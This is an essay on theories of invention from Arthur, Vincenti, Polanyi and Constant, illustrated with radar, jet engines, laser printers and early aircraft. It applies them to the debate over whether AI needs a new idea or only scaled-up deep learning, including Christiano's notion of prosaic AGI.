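# New principles and new combinations in technological change, and whether the difference can be drawn in AI

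## The question and the words needed to ask it

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence expect present methods, with more computing power, more data and a lot of engineering, to lead to machines that can do any intellectual work a person can. Others think a new idea is missing and that engineering can't substitute for it. Economists, engineers and historians have argued for more than a century about the general form of this question, which is when a change in technology is an invention and when it only improves or rearranges what people already had.

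The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the AI version of the question in a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, when most arguments about language models were about OpenAI's GPT-3. He distinguished the question cognitive scientists ask, which is whether people think and speak the way such models do, from the one engineers ask. Engineers want to know whether to scale up deep learning (the training of large neural networks) or add different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a system for reasoning with propositions. The engineers' question is the relevant one here. Both of Pinker's examples are old, since programmers were building "expert systems" out of stored facts and rules decades before GPT-3. So someone can believe that deep learning lacks something important without believing that a new idea is needed.

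### Prosaic AI

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who works on getting AI systems to try to do what people want, named the engineering view "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence). A prosaic AGI can replicate human behavior, and building it takes no "qualitatively new ideas about 'how intelligence works.'" Christiano put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%, mainly because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years compared with methods that depend on someone understanding thought.

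The definition is hard to apply. Suppose two researchers bet in 2016 on whether AI would need a new idea to match people at everything, and a system that does so then arrives. It is a transformer, the neural network design from 2017 that underlies most large language models, with further training by trial and error. One researcher claims the money because the system is still a neural network. The other replies that the transformer was the missing idea. They agree on every fact about the system but can't settle the bet until they agree on what counts as a new idea.

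Christiano leaned toward the first researcher's view. He expected people to learn a lot about model architectures, optimization strategies and auxiliary objectives on the way to prosaic AGI, and he counted all of this as details. But counting it as details already involves deciding where to draw the line, and the definition alone gives no rule for doing that.

In a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Robert Wiblin asked Christiano how much the architecture can change before the result is no longer prosaic AI. Christiano answered that a safety researcher can treat the AI as a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs, and adjusts to do better when somebody specifies how good the outputs were. He considered anything that fits this description close enough, because safety techniques developed for one such box should carry over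 to the next. He accepted that machine learning researchers might find the eventual system very different from their work in 2018.

That is a sensible answer for someone deciding which research to do. It doesn't measure novelty, and Christiano didn't claim it did. A change could surprise every specialist in the field and still leave the system prosaic in his sense.

Whether a technique counts as new also depends on the starting date. Christiano thought that the systems of 2018 were very similar to what people had imagined in the late 1980s, and that someone carefully surveying possible techniques in 1990 would have given more than a tenth of their attention to such systems. Deep learning is therefore an old idea that began to work if the starting date is 1990, though it would count as new from an early enough date.

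Wiblin also raised the worry that present methods might have the wrong structure and stop improving before reaching general intelligence. Christiano replied that people can search over architectures too, much as evolution searched over genomes, so the question becomes mostly how much computation the search takes. This makes the definition even harder to apply, because if an automated search found a design that nobody had thought of, it would be unclear whether AI had needed a new idea or only enough computation.

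### The altimeter

Most of the terms needed to ask this question come from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His paper *The structure of invention* (2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfill a human purpose. A technology can be a device, a process or an algorithm, and his examples include a type of diesel engine, a filtration process in chemical engineering and a speech recognition algorithm. The purpose can be vague. A computer has no single explicit purpose, as Arthur points out, and neither does a chatbot.

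Every technology exploits some phenomenon, a reliable effect that exists whether or not anyone uses it. For example, air pressure falls with altitude. Arthur calls the idea of using this effect to measure altitude a principle. Such an idea exists only because people have purposes. An altimeter applies that principle. Arthur's full term is "base principle", while the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the engineer Walter Vincenti wrote "operational principle". This report uses "operating principle" in place of all these terms to mean the idea of using a phenomenon for a purpose.

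The phenomenon doesn't have to be physical. Arthur allows any repeatable effect from nature, logic, behavior or organization, and gives a case from radio that rests on a piece of trigonometry. Multiply two waves with frequencies f₁ and f₂, and the result contains two new frequencies, their difference and their sum:

sin(2πf₁t) · sin(2πf₂t) = ½ cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t) − ½ cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t)

Radio engineers use this identity to shift an incoming signal to a frequency that is easier to handle. The identity is the phenomenon, and using it to shift the signal is the principle. The vocabulary is useful for AI only if mathematical facts like this one can count as phenomena, because the effects that matter in AI are mathematical and statistical.

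A component is a part with its own task. In a traditional altimeter a sealed metal capsule swells as the outside pressure drops, a linkage magnifies the movement, and a needle shows it on a dial. The capsule is a technology too, because it is a means to a purpose (turning pressure into movement). It has its own principle and its own phenomenon, the springiness of thin metal. Technologies therefore consist of other technologies, which Arthur calls recursiveness, and he says the hierarchy can be as many as five or six layers deep.

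The level of a change is the place in that hierarchy at which someone describes it. If an electronic pressure sensor replaces the metal capsule, the principle is new at the level of the capsule but not at the level of the altimeter, which still gets height from pressure. If the altimeter instead measures height by timing a radio echo from the ground, the altimeter itself works on a new principle. Both changes might look equally drastic to the technician installing them.

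### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and produces other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Layers of simple units do the calculation. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and distorts the sum slightly before passing it on, for example by turning any negative result into zero. Without this distortion, all the layers together could do no more than a single round of multiplying and adding.

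People choose the architecture, meaning how many units there are and how they connect. Training finds the weights, of which a large model has billions.

The method is gradient descent, which can be shown with a one-weight network. The network computes w × x, with w starting at 1, and has one training example, in which x = 2 and the right answer is 6. It outputs 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of this error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Because the slope is negative, raising w lowers the error. Gradient descent moves w a small step against the slope. If the step is 0.05 times the slope's size, w becomes 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the error drops to 5.76. Repeating the process brings w closer to 3. Large networks are trained the same way, with many examples and a slope for every weight. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the output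 back to the input.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano reduced the recipe to three steps: define a class of models, define an objective, and use gradient descent to find a model that scores well on it. The finished network embodies a particular way of thinking that nobody wrote down. According to Christiano, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, wanted to understand such ways of thinking directly, partly because people might then design them more efficiently. He also took them to believe that a very different approach could well be as efficient as current machine learning, or more so. Christiano didn't accept this. He thought there is probably an easiest path to AI for society as it stands, and that every departure from it adds difficulty. So a disagreement about efficiency underlies the one about ideas, and a new idea could work without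 being needed.

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The error is about 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and about 0.7 if it was 50%. Developers can train on most of the public internet because the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. To write, the model picks a token based on its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

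In next-token prediction, the target is always text that a person or another machine has already written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, these are scored, and training makes the tokens in the high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from people saying which answer they prefer, or from a program that checks the result, such as one that tests whether code runs. A model trained this way can get better at producing answers that appear in no existing text, provided that it sometimes produces a good one and the scoring method can identify it.

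### Three tests that overlap

Knowing how the training works helps explain why people who agree about the history still disagree about the ideas. Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* counts four advances as breakthroughs: deep neural networks in 2012, transformers in 2017, training on human preferences in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. It argues that the mechanisms behind all four existed by the 1990s. The error measure for next-token prediction goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning to 1992. On this account, each breakthrough came when developers could use a new source of data: labeled images, then the web, then human judgments, then automatic checkers.

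This isn't quite a contradiction, because "breakthrough" refers to the effect on the field and "new idea" to the age of the mechanism. But a reader asking whether the transformer was an invention could conclude either yes or no, and would mostly have learned which test the writer had in mind.

Theorists of technology have proposed three tests that are more careful than this. Arthur requires an invention to achieve its purpose through an operating principle that is new to that purpose. Vincenti separates normal design, in which engineers know from the start how the device works and what general shape it should take, from radical design, in which they largely don't know how to arrange it and may not know how it will work. A third tradition, whose early members include the economist Joseph Schumpeter, holds that every new technology is a combination of old ones.

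These three views overlap, and Arthur holds two of them. In the same paper in which he makes a new principle the mark of invention, he says he is building on the idea that combination is central. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) repeats the point about combination, using the example of the laser printer, which Gary Starkweather developed at Xerox in the early 1970s. The computer, the laser and the xerographic copier already existed, and Starkweather had a computer steer a laser beam to draw an image on a copier's drum. The printer was clearly a combination, and it was also an invention by Arthur's test, because the line printers of the time struck fixed characters onto paper and no office printer had worked by drawing with light.

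Arthur can hold both views because one is about what a new technology consists of and the other is about what makes it new. Vincenti's distinction between radical and normal design is about what the designers know when they start work, so the same device can be a radical design for the first team to attempt it and a normal one for a team ten years later.

So a list of old parts is no evidence against invention. If the mechanisms of the four AI advances date from the 1990s or before, then all four were combinations, as the laser printer was. Any of them was also an invention in Arthur's sense if it served its purpose by a principle that nobody had used for that purpose before.

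## Brian Arthur on invention as a new principle for a purpose

Arthur wanted to explain where technologies such as radar and the turbojet come from, and he found earlier theories of little help. In 1929 the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher had put an act of insight at the center of invention, but that insight depended on a lucky arrangement of events or thoughts, so Arthur could not use it to compare inventions. Other writers had borrowed from Darwin, arguing that engineers vary existing designs and the best variants survive. Arthur thought this explained improvements but not radar, since nobody got radar by randomly varying the radio circuits of the 1930s. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* he similarly argues that the jet engine did not come from accumulated changes to the piston engine, nor the computer from accumulated changes to electromechanical calculators.

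If some technologies need an explanation of their own, there has to be a way to pick them out.

### Why the principle and not the parts

Arthur defines a technology as radically novel if it achieves its purpose through a different principle from those people had used for that purpose before. He describes a technology as having a purpose, a set of components, an architecture (the way the components fit together) and an operating principle. A large change in any of these could in theory count as an invention, but he rules out the first three with the example of the personal computer. People keep finding new purposes for it, and manufacturers constantly replace its components and occasionally its architecture, yet it remains a personal computer.

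Radar is an example of a new principle serving an existing purpose. In the early 1930s, people detected aircraft beyond the horizon by listening for them. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, Arthur describes people with very sharp hearing listening through big concrete trumpets. Radar instead sent out radio pulses and picked up the faint echoes from the aircraft. The sound of a bomber 30 kilometers away takes almost 90 seconds to arrive, during which a bomber flying at 360 kilometers an hour covers another 9 kilometers. A radio echo makes the round trip in 0.0002 seconds. Better trumpets could have picked up fainter engines, but they couldn't have removed the delay, which comes from the speed of sound.

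The laser printer passes the test because it drew with light, so it could print any image a computer could produce, not just a line printer's fixed characters. The turbojet passes too. Until the 1930s, an aircraft's piston engine turned a propeller. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air and fuel burns in it. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then leaves through a nozzle at high speed, pushing the aircraft forward.

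Arthur calls James Watt's steam engine an improvement rather than an invention because Watt added a component, the separate condenser, and kept the principle of Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine. Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next load of steam went into heating it up again. Watt let the steam condense in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot and the engine burned far less coal. Arthur also says that Watt's case proves that improvements can sometimes matter more to the economy than inventions do, so his criterion doesn't measure importance.

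Arthur's argument for the criterion is fairly thin. He says that it fits our intuition and "has the right feel to it." He also says that whenever we call a novel technology an invention, we find a new principle, but he supports this with three examples he chose himself and doesn't look for a counterexample. The definition is best treated as a proposal about how to use the word "invention." Such a proposal is worth adopting if the things it groups together have something else in common, and Arthur spends most of his paper trying to show that they do, by describing how inventions come about.

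### Starting from a need or from an effect

Some inventions start from a need. In the 1920s aircraft designers realized that planes could go faster in the thin air at high altitude, but piston engines had trouble getting enough oxygen there and propellers had less air to push against. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, turned these problems into a list of requirements. He wanted a power unit that was light and efficient, could make up for the thin air, and if possible had no propeller.

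In 1929 Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a fan inside a duct, driven by a piston engine. Arthur points out that each came from a technology with some other use. Then Whittle thought of replacing the piston engine with a turbine. He was back to the gas turbine, but this one produced a jet instead of turning a propeller. He later found it odd that such a simple idea had taken him so long. Hans von Ohain had much the same idea in Germany at nearly the same time.

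Engineers already knew about gas turbines and mostly thought they were hopeless. *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (Whittle, 1945) explains that the compressor uses up work the turbine produces, so the engine is only useful if enough is left over. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a perfect turbine would yield 100 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 60, leaving 40. If each machine is 80% efficient, the turbine yields 80 and the compressor needs 75, which leaves 5. At 75%, the turbine yields 75 and the compressor needs 80, so the engine can't run at all. Hotter gas would have increased the turbine's output, but the available materials couldn't stand it. Whittle didn't share the pessimism, and noticed "a curious tendency" to assume that the low efficiencies people usually quoted were inevitable.

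The skeptics had good figures for the turbines and compressors of their day, but they treated a limit of those components as a limit of the principle. The delay in hearing a distant bomber, by contrast, was a limit of the principle, as the physics of sound makes obvious. It was much less obvious in 1929 which kind of limit the gas turbine faced, and anyone who says that deep learning has reached its limit has to show which kind they have found.

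Other inventions start from a phenomenon, usually a newly discovered one. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895, the principle of using them to look inside the body was almost immediately clear. Within two months he circulated an article that contained a picture of the bones in his wife's hand.

Penicillin took longer. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that something in a mold stopped bacteria from growing. John Tyndall had noticed the effect in 1876 and André Gratia in the 1920s, but according to Arthur, Fleming was the one who clearly stated a use for it and experimented systematically to develop a treatment. So for half a century some scientists knew of the phenomenon, but there was no principle. Usable penicillin took another 13 years. Somebody had to isolate the active substance, purify it, stabilize it, work out its chemical structure, show that it cured people,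 and find a way to produce it. Fleming lacked the expertise for much of this, and a team of biochemists at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain did it.

An invention links a purpose to an effect that can serve it, whichever of the two the inventor starts from. Both the purpose and the effect can be old. Even the principle is usually borrowed from another use, and Arthur says principles are "never invented from nothing." The German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer had patented a device in 1904 that used radio waves to prevent collisions at sea. Kary Mullis said of his invention, the polymerase chain reaction (the standard way of making many copies of a piece of DNA), that "every step involved had been done already."

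So the principle only has to be new to the purpose, not to the world. A historian of AI who traces a method to a 1992 paper would still have to find out what people used it for at the time.

### Most of the work comes after the idea

Once inventors have a principle, they have to build something that uses it, which raises new problems. Solving those raises further problems, and so on down until existing components and methods can handle all that remain. Arthur calls this recursive problem solving and says it is often the bulk of the work.

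The laser printer is Arthur's most detailed case. Gary Starkweather thought of drawing on a copier drum with a laser, an idea George White had also experimented with at a company called Electro-Optical Systems. Starkweather's difficulty was that a commercial printer had to finish each page within a few seconds. To print that fast at high resolution, the laser beam would have to switch on and off 50 million times a second. At that rate, without pauses, it could cover a letter-size page in one second at about 730 dots per inch.

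Starkweather built a very fast shutter from a polarizing filter and a piezoelectric cell, a device that responds mechanically to a voltage. People also believed that intense laser light would gradually make the drum's coating less sensitive. He ran a long series of tests and found that it didn't.

The laser was also too heavy to scan lines onto the drum by moving back and forth thousands of times a second. Starkweather therefore kept it still and bounced the beam off a spinning mirror with many flat faces. As the mirror turned, each face swept the beam across the drum and drew one thin line.

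This created a new problem, because the lines would be unevenly spaced unless neighboring facets were aligned to within 6 arc-seconds, or one six-hundredth of a degree. A reflection doubles the error in the mirror's angle, so a facet that is off by 6 arc-seconds displaces its line by about 0.06 millimeters at a distance of one meter, roughly the thickness of a hair. Machining mirrors that precisely would have cost far too much. Starkweather, whose main expertise was in optics, designed a cylindrical lens that kept the lines close to their proper places despite slight misalignments. Arthur calls each of Starkweather's solutions "a mini-invention of its own."

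The atomic bomb was an extreme case of the same process. By the late 1930s many physicists knew that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy, but they lacked a way to separate uranium-235, which can sustain the reaction, from the chemically similar and much more common uranium-238. In one method, engineers pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Even under ideal conditions, one unit raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of only 1.0043, so enriching natural uranium from about 0.7% uranium-235 to 90% would take about 1,700 steps in a row. The gas also corroded the pump seals, so the engineers made a new kind of seal from a new plastic, Teflon.

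In Arthur's account of the Wright brothers, people accepted by 1900 that an internal combustion engine could propel an aircraft and fixed wings could lift it. The Wrights worked out how to control and stabilize the machine, which wing shapes gave good lift, and how to build a light enough engine and an efficient enough propeller. On The Jim Rutt Show, Arthur declined to call them the inventors of the aircraft and said they were the people who made it possible. This fits his view that invention is a process that ends only when something works, and that several people can share it.

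So "AI needs a new idea" is ambiguous even for someone who accepts Arthur's criterion. It could mean that nobody has yet found the principle by which a machine could match people at everything. It could also mean that the principle is known but one of the subproblems still needs its own new principle, as the bomb needed a method of separating uranium.

### What Arthur concedes

Arthur's definition has gray areas, which he counts in its favor because people often disagree about whether a principle is new to a purpose. He himself describes the cavity magnetron, the tube that produced powerful microwaves for British radar, in two ways. He first writes that John Randall and Harry Boot "hit on the principle" of the device by combining the high power of earlier magnetrons with the resonant cavities of another tube, the klystron. Later in the paper he uses it as an example of how many so-called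 inventions are really improvements on earlier versions of a known idea. Engineers had been experimenting with magnetrons for a decade, and Hans Hollmann had received an American patent on a cavity magnetron two years before Randall and Boot's work. Both descriptions may be right, but if Arthur can apply his own criterion in two ways to a well-documented device from the 1940s, it is hard to expect agreement about a recent AI model.

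Arthur also concedes that inventors use the same kind of thinking as ordinary designers. Both combine effects they know how to produce, as Ernest Lawrence did when he designed the cyclotron (a particle accelerator). With an invention, though, nobody has solved the overall problem satisfactorily before, and the principle is new to the purpose. The subproblems may also run several levels deep, and the solutions may be far from standard. Arthur thinks these differences make invention harder but not "qualitatively different from design."

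This means his criterion is useful for sorting finished technologies but not much help in classifying the work that produces them. A researcher who spends a year stopping training runs from failing might be improving an old technology or completing a new one, and an observer couldn't tell which by watching the work. It is also harder to defend the definition as a way of finding things that come about in the same manner, because a common method can't set inventions apart if design uses it too.

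Finally, Arthur concedes that his theory doesn't cover things like legal systems and trading arrangements, which nobody deliberately designs. It also doesn't cover modern combinatorial chemistry or synthetic biology, where researchers combine pieces at random and test the results for some use. In his account, an inventor connects a purpose with an effect and then builds something that exploits it. But a chemist who screens thousands of random molecules may find one that works before anyone has an idea of how it works. Arthur knew this kind of search well, since he and Wolfgang Polak had run a simulation in which random combinations produced useful logic circuits, as he recounts in *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (2016). Training a neural network also uses search to find something that works, although the search isn't random in the same way, so it matters how far this exception extends.

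### Getting better on the same principle

In his 2009 book, *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur says more about what happens to a technology after its invention. Aronson's (2010) review of the book lists four mechanisms of innovation: small advances in standard engineering, radically novel technologies, internal changes to existing technologies, and new bodies of technology that transform industries. Only radically novel technologies meet Arthur's 2007 criterion by definition.

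A technology can change internally in two ways. One is internal replacement, in which engineers swap a part for a better one. Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, gives the example of the jet engine, whose designers adopted better materials and replaced radial compressors, which push air outward, with axial ones, which push it straight back. The other is structural deepening, in which engineers add a subsystem to get around a limit. For example, turbine blades melt at very high temperatures, so designers added a system to cool them.

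The parts added to a technology then need further parts to support them. Engineers raised the pressure in jet engines by using many compressors in a row. To make these work in different flying conditions, they added adjustable vanes that regulate the incoming air, and the vanes needed a control system. The high-pressure air could now surge backward through the compressor, so they added valves to release it, and the valves needed sensors and controls. Arthur (1993) recalls in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?* that Whittle's prototype worked with a single moving part, the joined compressor and turbine. According to the 2008 slides, the prototype had a few hundred parts in all, while a modern engine has more than 22,000 and is 40 to 50 times as powerful. By the 2007 criterion, the modern engine is still the same technology as the prototype.

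The slides also describe Geoff Marcy and Paul Butler's method for finding planets around other stars. A planet pulls its star slightly back and forth, and this motion shifts the frequency of the star's light. Saturn makes the Sun move at about 3 meters a second, which would shift the spectrum by only about 0.0005 of a pixel on the detector. The astronomers passed the starlight through iodine vapor, which marks it with lines of known frequency to measure against. The iodine's temperature drifted, so they added a system to stabilize it. They corrected for the Earth's motion with NASA data and an algorithm. They then corrected for blurring inside the instrument and used better statistics for faint changes in brightness. From 1990 on, the slowest motion they could measure fell from about 50 meters a second to about 1.

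Each fix moved the limit somewhere else. Arthur remarks that one could draw a smooth learning curve through the results, but not learn from it how the astronomers achieved them. The gain was fiftyfold with no change in principle, so rapid progress doesn't by itself show that there was a new idea.

In Arthur's view, deepening can't improve a technology indefinitely. When a technology reaches its limits, engineers add subsystems to extend them. As the subsystems accumulate, returns diminish, and eventually a new principle replaces the old one. The piston aircraft engine of the 1930s had become "incurably complicated", in the words of the 1993 essay, when the simple jet engine replaced it. The jet engine became complicated in turn.

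This cycle is hard to use as a test of whether a field needs a new idea, because it is much easier to recognize after a new principle has arrived than before. Arthur gives no threshold for how elaborate a field's systems must become or how small its gains must be, and he says that replacement and deepening are not predictable. The astronomers' method kept improving the whole time it was growing more elaborate.

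The book describes one more kind of change, which Arthur calls redomaining, in which an old purpose passes to a different domain. A domain is a cluster of technologies that use related phenomena, such as optics or electronics. HackerNoon illustrates this with his example of canals, which depend on the fact that heavy things float and move easily on water. When a society starts moving its goods by rail, it relies on a different domain, with its own phenomena and skills. On The Jim Rutt Show, Arthur gives banking as another case. Banks knew how to keep accounts long before computers. Around 1970 they began to pick out the parts of the new digital technology that they could use and combine them with what they already did. Nobody had to invent anything when a particular bank switched over, but the effect on banking was enormous.

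### Arthur on AI in 2025

In March 2025 Long Chen, the president of Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou, asked Arthur how he would rank the recent breakthroughs in AI (*What Makes Us Human*, Arthur and Chen, 2025). Arthur replied that he doesn't usually call a technology radically different, but that this era was "truly revolutionary." He compared AI with the arrival of the printing press in Europe and said that someone looking back from 2100 would obviously pick out AI as the major economic event of the 2020s. He thought the full effects might take 10 to 15 years, or even 25 to 40.

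These are judgments about consequences. Arthur's technical history of AI in the conversation was very short. He said that deep learning came to image recognition 10 to 15 years earlier, and that generative AI, which could draft contracts, design mechanical tools and write programs, appeared in 2022. He described what the systems can do but not how they do it. When Chen asked whether AI can think, Arthur brought up the washing machine, which does a job that people used to do but isn't like a person. The washing machine serves an old purpose by a new means, but Arthur used it to talk about human uniqueness and didn't ask what the new means is in AI.

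Chen also asked whether the progress of AI fits the ideas in *The Nature of Technology*. "Yes, absolutely," Arthur answered, and said that technology evolves at its own pace and in ways that governments can do little to steer. People keep uncovering new phenomena, he said, "whether in electronics, algorithms, or physics." This is as close as he came to his theory of invention, and it suggests he would count an effect found in algorithms as a phenomenon, but he didn't name one that AI exploits. The introduction to the conversation describes deep learning as a combination of earlier technologies, but the Academy wrote that passage.

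So Arthur called AI revolutionary without applying his criterion to it. The comparison with printing doesn't establish that AI meets the criterion, because he had used Watt's engine to show that a technology can transform an economy without a new principle. To apply the criterion, he would have had to choose a purpose, such as recognizing objects in photographs, and then identify the principle earlier programs used for it and the principle deep learning uses.

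## Walter Vincenti on normal and radical design

Applying Arthur's criterion requires stating the principle on which a technology works and deciding how much detail to include. Michael Polanyi had written about this half a century before Arthur. He had been a research chemist and co-owned several patents before he became known as a philosopher, and he often used patents to explain what a machine is. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, borrowed Polanyi's idea of an operating principle for *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (Vincenti, 1990). He was less interested in whether a principle is new than in what designers know when they begin.

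### What physics leaves out

In his 1954 lecture *Rules of Rightness*, Polanyi said that a machine's principle describes its parts and how each one helps to achieve the machine's purpose by acting on the others. In a pendulum clock, falling weights drive the mechanism, the pendulum lets it advance at regular intervals, and the hands show the time. A clockmaker can follow this principle in brass or wood and at almost any size. A patent meant to cover every version of a machine therefore mentions materials only where the principle depends on them.

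Polanyi argued that physics and chemistry can't supply such a description. Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar machine and makes a complete physical and chemical map of it. They could predict where its parts would be in any circumstances, and explain why a shaft snapped, but they couldn't tell whether the machine was working or breaking down. To know that, they would have to guess what the machine is for and how it is supposed to work.

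Physics can still rule out a principle. In 1663 the Marquis of Worcester described a wheel that would supposedly turn forever as the weights on its rim fell one after another. The wheel has a principle, but Polanyi pointed out that it can't work because it contradicts the conservation of energy.

Polanyi's principles contain more detail than Arthur's. Arthur can state the principle of the altimeter in a few words (get height from air pressure), while Polanyi would go through the parts and what each one does. The level of detail affects what counts as new. Watt's separate condenser has its own function, so a full description of how his engine works differs from one of Newcomen's. Polanyi also thought that patent law recognizes an invention when it establishes a new operating principle, and Watt received a patent for the condenser in 1769. Arthur calls the same engine an improvement. He and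 Polanyi could agree completely on how the engine works and still disagree about whether its principle was new.

Polanyi's second requirement was that an invention be surprising. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* (1958) quoted in Beira's *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, he wrote that "a considerable logical gap" must separate an invention from what came before. People can't cross such a gap by applying the rules they already have. Its width measures the ingenuity of the invention, and in doubtful cases a court decides whether it is wide enough. Invention therefore comes in degrees, and since the gap is measured from what people already know, the same idea might lie across a wide gap in one decade and a narrow one in the next.

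### Predicting that a working technology will fail

Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn*, argues that Polanyi likely influenced Kuhn. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described long periods of "normal science" within an accepted framework and occasional revolutions that replace the framework. The historian Edward Constant adapted this idea to engineering in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He used "normal technology" to mean the usual work of a community of engineers, which is to improve an accepted design or apply it under "new or more stringent conditions."

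In Kuhn's account, a scientific revolution starts with anomalies, which are results that the accepted theory can't explain. Work on the turbojet began without the obvious engineering equivalent, a failing machine. The piston engine and propeller were still improving. Constant therefore introduced the "presumptive anomaly." Engineers face one when science gives them reason to believe that a technology that works well now will fail, or work badly, under conditions they expect to meet later, or that a very different technology would do much better.

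His example is the propeller at speeds near that of sound. The tip of a propeller blade moves in a circle and also moves forward with the aircraft. If the aircraft flies at speed V and a propeller of diameter D turns n times a second, the speed of the tip through the air is

v = √(V² + (πnD)²)

If a propeller 3 meters across turns 25 times a second, the rotation alone moves its tips at 236 meters a second. When the aircraft flies at 360 kilometers an hour, the tips' total speed is 256 meters a second, and at 720 kilometers an hour it is 309. Sound travels at about 300 meters a second at an altitude of 10 kilometers, so at the higher speed the tips are supersonic. Shock waves then form on the blades, drag rises, and the propeller wastes much of the engine's power.

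A smaller or slower propeller postpones the problem. But the formula also shows that v is always greater than V, so an aircraft flying at nearly the speed of sound will have blades that move faster than sound, whatever n and D are. The problem could be found without a fast aircraft. British researchers reported in 1919 that they had run a nine-foot propeller until its tips reached 1,180 feet (360 meters) a second, and that the usual flow of air broke down as the tips approached the speed of sound.

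A presumptive anomaly is better evidence for the need for a new principle than anything in Arthur's cycle of growing complexity, because engineers can identify it before the new principle arrives. It requires a theory or measurement that covers conditions in which nobody has yet used the technology, and that applies to the principle and not just the current parts. The case against the gas turbine in the 1920s was only about the parts. Someone who says that deep learning can't reach human ability is claiming a presumptive anomaly and needs an argument more like the one about propeller tips.

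Even a sound argument of this kind doesn't show engineers what to build instead. According to a history published by NASA, researchers at its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), studied high-speed airflow in the 1920s and 1930s to design better airfoils, the cross-sections of wings and blades. So engineers who wanted to keep the propeller could use the same science that cast doubt on it at high speeds.

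### A century between the principle and the airplane

Vincenti thought that designers usually start with an operating principle and what he called the normal configuration, the general shape and arrangement that engineers agree best embodies that principle. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, list both as "fundamental design concepts", the first of six categories in Vincenti's account of what engineers know.

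The airplane had a principle long before it had a normal configuration. Early researchers expected a single system to provide both lift and forward motion, as a bird's wings do, so they built machines with flapping wings, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Around 1800 George Cayley, an English baronet, separated the two functions, with a fixed wing to hold the machine up and something else to push it forward. In 1804 he launched a small glider with a kite-like wing and a tail, and it flew down a hillside.

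Cayley also knew that he lacked a suitable engine, and in *On Aerial Navigation* (Cayley, 1809–1810) he considered how to make a steam engine light enough for flight. He proposed replacing the boiler with a mass of narrow metal tubes, because a narrow tube can hold high pressure with much thinner walls than a large vessel. His estimates for the weight of the engine, the burning cinders, and an hour's coal and water add up to about 160 pounds.

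According to Beira, Polanyi said in the 1960s that anyone who claims an invention is claiming that people will overcome all the difficulties of realizing it, and that only practice can test this. Testing Cayley's idea took about a century. Bradshaw and Lienert's *The Invention of the Airplane* counts at least 100 designs built and tested between 1799 and 1909. Of the 39 that inventors other than the Wright brothers tested up to 1906, only four flew farther than 300 feet. Hiram Maxim spent £20,000 on a four-ton steam-powered machine with a wingspan of over 100 feet. In 1894 it rose about two feet and broke a guard rail, and it never flew again.

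Octave Chanute, a more careful engineer, built a glider in 1896 with six pairs of wings that he could move around. He started with all six pairs at the front, found the machine top-heavy, and tried other arrangements until he had five at the front and one at the rear. This version flew 82 feet, and then 188 feet after he added another surface above the wings.

Both of them had Cayley's principle. Also in 1896, Samuel Langley flew an unmanned, steam-powered machine with fixed wings 3,300 feet, which showed that the principle worked. But nobody knew how to arrange the parts of a powered machine so that it could carry a pilot and respond to the controls. Bradshaw and Lienert list nine features that the early inventors varied, such as the number of wings (from 1 to 80), their curvature and the position of the tail. Multiplying the options gives 12,960,000 combinations. Cayley's principle ruled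 out flapping wings but left nearly all of these combinations open.

The Wrights got through them faster because they rarely tested a whole aircraft to answer a single question. In 1899 they built a kite with a five-foot wingspan to see whether twisting the wings would control roll. They flew their gliders of 1900 and 1901 mostly as unmanned kites, measured the pull with a spring balance, and found much less lift than they expected. So they went home, built wind tunnels, and measured the lift and drag of 50 wing designs in three weeks.

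In an idealized case with three independent problems and ten possible solutions to each, this method takes 30 tests, while testing every complete machine takes 1,000. Bradshaw and Lienert think this explains the Wrights' speed better than the usual reasons do, since many less successful inventors also worked in teams, had little money or were good at building light structures. They accept that the Wrights' concern with active control was also unusual, but point out that it can't explain the work on wings and propellers. The comparison shows that inventors in 1900 already had the principle, but because it includes only one clear success, it can't show how much the method contributed.

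It also exposes a gap in Vincenti's scheme. Stacey and colleagues still consider his categories the most useful for explaining what engineers know, but find no proper place in them for methods, meaning explicit procedures for getting a result. If Bradshaw and Lienert are right, the Wrights' main advantage was a method. A list of new principles and new configurations would omit that method, even though it may be why they flew first.

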